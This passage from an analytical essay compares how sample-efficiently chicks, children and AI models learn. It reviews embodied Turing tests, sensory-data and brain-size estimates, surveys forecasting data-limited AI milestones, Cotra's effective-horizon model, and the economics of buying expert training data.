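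The test was easier for the networks than for the chicks in two ways. First, the networks had labels, which the chicks never did. After the unlabelled training, the researchers fitted a classifier to labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the twelfth. With labelled pictures from only one range, the networks did worse, though still well above chance. Second, the camera kept the object in the centre of its view as it crossed the box, so the networks didn't have to learn where to look.

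Programs that had to control a virtual body did much worse. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) put 312 agents in the virtual boxes and rewarded them for finding new sights. All the chicks imprinted and 87% recognised their object from new viewpoints, compared with 37% and 5% of the agents. Rewarding novelty may simply be the wrong way to imitate a bird that stays close to what it knows.

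In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) instead rewarded agents for keeping the object large in their view. Most agents learned to approach it, but none recognised it reliably against new backgrounds, whereas all the chicks did. Giving the agents large pretrained vision networks, including one from the DINO family, didn't help. Parts of those networks did separate the object from the background, so Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents failed to learn which features to use.

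Together, these experiments suggest that a chick's advantage comes more from knowing what to do with what it sees than from learning to see. This fits Marblestone's emphasis on objectives. The body may contribute too. In a March talk, Samantha Wood (2026) argued that such abilities can emerge when general-purpose networks control bodies structured for a particular task. The chicks' skill also has limits. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that they don't recognise line drawings of objects they know.

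### How much the senses add

If a chick receives three million images in a week, a child must receive far more data than a count of words suggests. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the two eyes together send the brain about 12 million bits a second, after allowing for the overlap between them. By age 12 a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds:

12 million × 200 million = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

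The essay estimates that 40 trillion tokens of text, at about four bits each, contain a fifteenth as much information as 12 years of vision. By the same conversion, those 12 years would equal 600 trillion tokens, whereas Patel's estimate for all the senses up to adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions. The two estimates differ at least several hundredfold, so neither can settle much. Much of what the eyes send also repeats what they sent a moment earlier.

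Byrnes replied in a comment on the essay that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He recalled, without checking, that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data. If so, a blind child would receive only about a seventh as much information as the 40 trillion tokens contain. But the essay's guess is that the other senses together add about as much as vision, in which case a blind child would receive nearly 15 times as much information as the tokens contain. His argument rules out a large data advantage only if his figure is roughly right, and nobody in the exchange had measured it.

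The argument from blind people also concerns what people can eventually do, not how quickly they learn a particular skill. Years of seeing surely help a person recognise a platypus from one photograph or learn to drive in 20 hours, and the abilities of blind people don't show otherwise. The argument is much stronger for grammar and abstract reasoning. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts the images people see should also count the images leading models train on.

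### Whether the brain is simply larger

Larger networks usually need less data to reach a given loss, so the brain's size might explain its sample efficiency. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with his estimate of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model, which makes the brain 20 times as large. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the ratio at 15, based on 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

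Under the Chinchilla scaling law, neither ratio would explain much of the human advantage. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, making a model 20 times as large would cut the data it needs to about a quarter, and even unlimited size would cut it only to about a seventh. People learn language from at least thousands of times less data than models do. A different training recipe might benefit more from size, but then the recipe would explain part of the advantage.

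Treating a synapse as a parameter is also doubtful. In one study cited in the essay, an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, so a synapse may do more than a parameter. But much of that detail may serve no purpose. Byrnes compares the neuron to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically even though a computer uses it only as a switch. Convolutional networks also reuse the same filter across the whole image, while the brain needs separate connections for each part of the visual field.

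The essay's strongest argument for size is about self-driving cars. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is less than a four-thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain. A network that small may need far more driving data to become reliable. But developers could first train a much larger network and then use it to train the small one, as Kim and colleagues did with language models, so the car's memory alone doesn't force them to collect more data. Size also doesn't explain the chick results, since the 10-layer network ended up more accurate than the 34-layer one.

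### Whether rehearsal counts as data

People remember single events, go over them later and imagine what might have happened instead. Some AI agents also learn from imagined experience. Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside a model of the game, which it built from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It never played the game itself during training. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the brain probably gets more out of its experience in a similar way, and that language models could too.

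Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count as well as real practice. Even if AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate its other 40 million, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. (Ye and colleagues put the total at 21 million.) He also points out that a person replaying a memory pays little attention to anything else, so rehearsal replaces new experience instead of adding to it. Another commenter suggested that unconscious simulation might run far faster than real life. Byrnes found this implausible but said he had no time to explain why.

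The right count depends on its purpose. A company with an expensive robot cares only about real attempts. To compare two ways of learning, we also have to count repetitions, because a learner that needs to see each image 100 times learns less from each look. Counting repetitions raises the deep Q-network's 925 hours on each Atari game to about 8,300, because it reused each frame about eight times.

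Rehearsal can't explain how people learn Frostbite, because they can play it well within minutes, which leaves almost no time to rehearse. It is a better explanation for Go, where professionals can review games for decades, and for Han and McClelland's experiment, where people did better if they had turned separate statements into a ranked list.

Priors are a more convincing explanation for Frostbite. One commenter cited a program with built-in general ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals that learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. Another replied that the program wasn't a deep network and so was no evidence about deep learning. The program is still evidence that good priors can make an ordinary learning method fast, as is the experiment in which people slowed down once a game's contents looked unfamiliar. But people wrote the program's priors, as they did for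 BPL, so it doesn't meet Byrnes's original challenge to name a general algorithm that could acquire such priors from a childhood's worth of experience.

### Why trained models still need so many examples

Patel argues that if pretraining does for a model what evolution, childhood and school do for a person, a trained model should learn each further skill as easily as an educated adult. He says that it doesn't. He describes companies using hundreds of experts for each skill to write sample answers and marking schemes, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. In training, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

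As a general claim, this conflicts with the few-shot results. GPT-3 could use an invented verb after one definition, GPT-4.1 translated into Kanuri about as well as a linguist with similar materials, and GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people to complete levels of unfamiliar games. A model with a programming language's manual in its prompt might not need any professors to learn the language.

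In these successes, however, the models kept nothing once the prompt was gone, and the tasks mostly used abilities the models already had, such as translating or testing a rule. GPT-3 did not learn to reverse the letters of a word, even with 100 examples.

Patel's objection is stronger when a model has to store a new skill in its weights. Han and McClelland's fine-tuned models learned more slowly and less flexibly than people. Song and colleagues' robot policy still often failed at a cleaning task after extensive pretraining and 100 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues gave pretrained Llama models further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, roughly ten times as many words as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered across all subjects.

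The amount of expert data that companies buy is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how much their models need. Companies also want reliable products, and learner B in the first section needs 16 times as much data each time it halves its error rate. Educated adults don't learn everything quickly either. They learn a second programming language much faster than their first because they already know most of what it requires.

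A fair test of Patel's objection would give educated adults and a trained model the same short course in a skill new to both, then test them without the materials. Han and McClelland's experiment comes closest, but it taught only a ranking of five names.

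## What sample efficiency implies for forecasts of AI progress

If trained models can't learn a new skill from a short course, as an educated adult can, companies may need years to automate work that people learn on the job. AI researchers have made forecasts about sample efficiency since 2016, when AI Impacts first asked them to predict when AI would reach the six data-limited milestones.

### The dates researchers gave

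The table shows when the median respondent thought each task would have a 50% chance of being feasible. The dates from the 2016 survey come from Levermore (2023), who reviewed its forecasts on AI Impacts' website. Those from the 2022 survey come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unseen objects | 2020–21 | 2025 | 4.5 years later |
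| Beat Atari novices after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | 6 years later |
| Recognise an object from one image | 2024 | 2027 | 3 years later |
| Match a novice at a random game in 10 minutes | 2026 | 2032 | 6 years later |
| Translate using one bilingual document | 2036 | 2032 | 4 years earlier |
| Beat the best Go players after 50,000 games | 2024–25 | 2032 | 7.5 years later |

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave all six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033. The individual dates appear only as points on a chart, which seems to list the tasks from earliest to latest. The rows above follow the same order, from grouping images to Go.

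Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for these six tasks became about five years later, compared with three years for all 32 tasks in both surveys. After six years of research, most of the data-limited milestones seemed hardly any closer. Alexander suspects this is partly habit, because people tend to say a hard but possible task is five or ten years away whenever someone asks. The Atari answers support his explanation. In 2021, EfficientZero greatly reduced the amount of play needed, but the median respondent in 2022 still put the milestone five years away, as in 2016.

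### How the wording of a question moves the dates

AI Impacts asks about each task in two ways. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half estimate how likely the task is to be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years version).

The two groups' answers often differ, though they would agree if both groups held the same views. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares the raw answers from 2023 about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent in the first group expected an even chance of this in 20 years, while the median respondent in the second group, asked about 20 years, gave it a 30% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's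 answers and averaged the curves, which put the even-chance date 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

The effect varies by task. Levermore checked ten of the 2016 forecasts and found that the fixed-years version gave later dates for five (including the random-game milestone), the same dates for three, and earlier dates for two (including the translation milestone).

Alexander doesn't say which version his dates come from, but his 2016 dates for the six tasks match Levermore's fixed-probabilities medians exactly. His 2022 dates are all whole numbers of years from the survey, so they are probably raw medians from the same version. The 2023 chart combines both versions, so comparing it directly with the table is misleading. Grace and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using only fixed-probabilities answers from 2022 and 2023 and leaving out the most extreme ones. The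 average forecasts for the six tasks moved 0.2 to 2.5 years earlier, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

Forecasts also depend on how analysts combine the answers. If three researchers give a task a 5%, 10% and 90% chance by some year, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Grace and colleagues use the mean. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better. A single date from any of these surveys therefore doesn't show the wide range of opinion or the several choices the analyst made.

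### How the forecasts have held up

Alexander graded the same 32 tasks against both surveys in 2023. The 2016 respondents had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents did much worse, as AI achieved nine tasks earlier than they expected and none later. ChatGPT, released three months after the 2022 survey, met five milestones that the median respondent had placed four to ten years away. AI had already achieved some of the other tasks, including winning at poker, when the researchers made their predictions.

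This is good evidence that experts have underestimated progress, but only one of the nine early tasks, grouping images, limited the data a system could learn from. Most of the others involved writing, answering questions or programming, for which developers could use as much text as they could find.

The 2016 forecasts show a similar difference. Levermore gave them a Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21 on all 32 tasks. Applying his method to each group separately gives 0.09 for the six data-limited tasks and 0.24 for the other 26. The largest errors were on six tasks, including transcribing speech and writing Python code, that AI had achieved even though the researchers' forecast for each was only 10%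 under his method.

The good score on data-limited tasks may come partly from how Levermore graded them. He counted a task as feasible only if someone had publicly done it, and few people had tried these tasks under the stated limits. Anyone grading them today would face the same problem.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Group images of unseen objects | Met in 2021, according to Alexander |
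| Beat Atari novices after 20 minutes | Plausibly feasible, but no published comparison with novices |
| Recognise an object from one image | Probably feasible for everyday objects, but no fair test against people |
| Match a novice at a random game in 10 minutes | Met for turn-based puzzle games, but not shown for games in general |
| Translate using one bilingual document | Probably feasible, but no test against a team of experts |
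| Beat the best Go players after 50,000 games | Unknown, because no leading program has trained under the limit |

The 2016 respondents expected all of these tasks except translation to be feasible by the end of 2026. If only publicly demonstrated tasks count, they were right about one of the five. By the survey's standard of feasibility, they may have been right about three or four, and too pessimistic about translation by about a decade. Someone would have to run the missing tests to find out, and the Atari test would be among the cheapest.

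### The effective horizon

Forecasts of general capability also depend on how much data machines need. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. A simplified version of her calculation is:

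training computation = computation per second of experience × effective horizon × number of samples

The effective horizon is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a change to a model improved it. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, so its horizon can be as short as a second. For a model learning to run a business, the results of a decision might take months to appear. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

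Suppose that a model uses 10^15 operations for each second of experience and needs 10^12 samples. If each sample covers one second of experience (a horizon of one second), training takes 10^27 operations. With a horizon of one hour, it takes 3,600 times as many. If the amount of computation a company can buy doubles every year, the longer horizon delays the model by about 12 years. A method that needed only a thousandth as many samples would shorten that delay by about ten years.

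Cotra gave weight to long horizons partly because of sample efficiency. To learn new skills as quickly as people do, a model might need meta-learning on a very large number of practice skills, each taking hours or days to learn. In a 2022 update, she wrote that such training might be unnecessary and that short horizons now seemed more plausible. This and several other changes moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

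In-context learning supports her revision, because GPT-3 acquired it from training only to predict the next token. But long horizons matter again when companies train models by trial and error on long tasks. If each attempt takes an hour and the model makes 1,000 attempts at one task, learning from that task takes 1,000 hours of total running time, even if many copies work at once.

### When expert data is worth buying

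In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel explains why such training also needs human experts. A model that learns by trial and error must sometimes succeed by itself, because training works by making its successful attempts more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, but if the chance per attempt is 0.001%, that falls to 1%. For skills at which the model almost never succeeds, companies first pay people to show it how. Patel points to job listings at the data companies Mercor and Surge for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, draft securities filings or write market research. He says this industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions.

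If every skill needs its own experts, automation can spread only as fast as companies buy data for one skill after another. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He said that models generalise much worse than people, meaning that what they learn on one task carries over less well to others. He compared a model to a student who becomes excellent at programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice, and said that a student who does well after 100 hours would probably go further in a career. He also suggested that developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models do better on tests than at work. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. His opinions are well informed, but he gave no measurement of how much worse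 models generalise.

Patel accepts that expensive training can still pay for itself. A company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. A person who had to read every public program on the internet to become a competent developer would never be worth training, and could afterwards work on only one project at a time.

An example shows where this argument fails. Suppose a company pays 300 experts $100 an hour for 100 hours each, so the data for one skill costs $3 million, and each use of the skill saves a customer $5.

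| Times the model uses the skill | Data cost per use | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $0.003 | Yes |
| 600,000 | $5 | Breaks even |
| 10,000 | $300 | No |

If the model needed a hundredth as much expert data, it would break even at 6,000 uses, and the task in the last row would become worth automating. In this example, sample efficiency determines how rare a task can be and still be worth automating. It matters a great deal for a procedure that only one factory uses and little for preparing standard invoices.

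The disagreement is therefore partly about how much paid work consists of rare tasks. Patel thinks this varies by job. Travel agents' work was predictable enough for earlier technology to automate, but he says software engineers regularly meet problems unlike anything in a model's training data. The example leaves out what a model can learn from its prompt. GPT-4.1 matched a linguist at translating Kanuri without needing expert-written practice tasks. If a factory's manual is good enough, a model might also be able to follow its procedure without extra training. The argument for delay is strongest where nobody has written the procedure down, or where workers improve over months through learning that a model would have to retain.

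### Whether automated researchers could close the gap

According to Patel, AI companies plan to deal with unpredictable jobs by automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers improve sample efficiency. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected the opposite order. They gave all six data-limited tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years, but thought a machine would take 12 years to be able to replicate a high-quality machine learning paper and 19 to be able to research and write one. Their median answer was "about even chance" when asked whether automating research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years.

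Clear feedback makes research on sample efficiency easier to automate. In a contest with short training runs, like Q Labs', an automated researcher could test thousands of ideas and get a clear score for each, as trial-and-error training requires. A model can therefore be useful in this research without learning as efficiently as a person.

It would take five or six fourfold savings like Kim and colleagues', multiplied together, to match even the lowest estimates of the human advantage in language, which are in the thousands. Methods found on small models also may not work on large ones. Patel left for a later essay the question of whether such researchers could succeed.

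### What the short lag of open models shows

Patel infers from the short lag between closed models and open ones that data drives progress. But the lag could also be short if a better learning method had caused the progress. Suppose a company discovers such a method and its model starts solving harder problems. A rival that trains on the model's solutions can copy much of that ability without knowing the method.

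The lag should therefore change our opinion only slightly. If we initially thought the two explanations equally likely, and thought a short lag 80% likely if data drives progress and 60% likely if methods do, seeing a short lag would raise the probability that data drives progress from 50% to 57%. The 2023 survey also weakly supports Patel. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower progress would have been with half as much of each input, respondents thought that cheaper computing had mattered most, followed by larger training sets, with better algorithms and researchers' effort mattering least. But these were opinions, formed before much of the recent growth in trial-and-error training.

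A better test would compare models on skills that rivals could not have copied. If open models matched closed ones on well-known benchmarks but fell behind on newly invented tasks, copied answers would explain their high scores, and the leaders would have some advantage in learning that rivals hadn't copied.

### Predictions that separate the two views

Both views predict that models will keep improving at common tasks and that AI companies' revenue will keep growing, so neither trend is evidence for one view over the other.

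| Observation | If the gap delays broad automation | If it need not |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours needed for each new skill | Stay high | Fall as models learn more skills |
| Scores on newly invented tasks | Lag well behind familiar tests until companies train for them | Rise soon after scores on familiar tests |
| Rare or company-specific work | Remains with people | Models learn it from manuals and short practice |
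| Research on data efficiency | Gains stay far below the human advantage | Gains speed up as machines do more of the research |

The strongest 2026 evidence against a long delay is the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and September. The rise surprised even the ARC Prize Foundation, another case of specialists underestimating progress on a benchmark. It also counts against reading Sutskever's remarks as describing a fixed limit, since it came within a year of the interview. But the companies may have trained on many similar games. Claude Opus 5's much smaller improvement on the Witness puzzles is consistent with a delay, though that result comes from a single model from July.

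The evidence still suggests that machines learn much less than people do from a fixed amount of text. BabyLM entrants have made slow progress since 2024, and the tenfold data saving that Q Labs claims is impressive but small compared with the human advantage. But these are mostly small efforts by people, so they don't show what automated research could achieve.

Patel's figures for the data industry are harder to interpret. Spending would grow if each skill stayed expensive, but also if skills became cheaper and companies bought many more of them. He also predicts that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026, because AI will make them more productive. That could happen whether or not models learn efficiently. The most useful measure would be the hours of expert work a company needs to bring each generation of models to a fixed standard in a new skill. AI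 companies and their data suppliers could calculate this from their own records.
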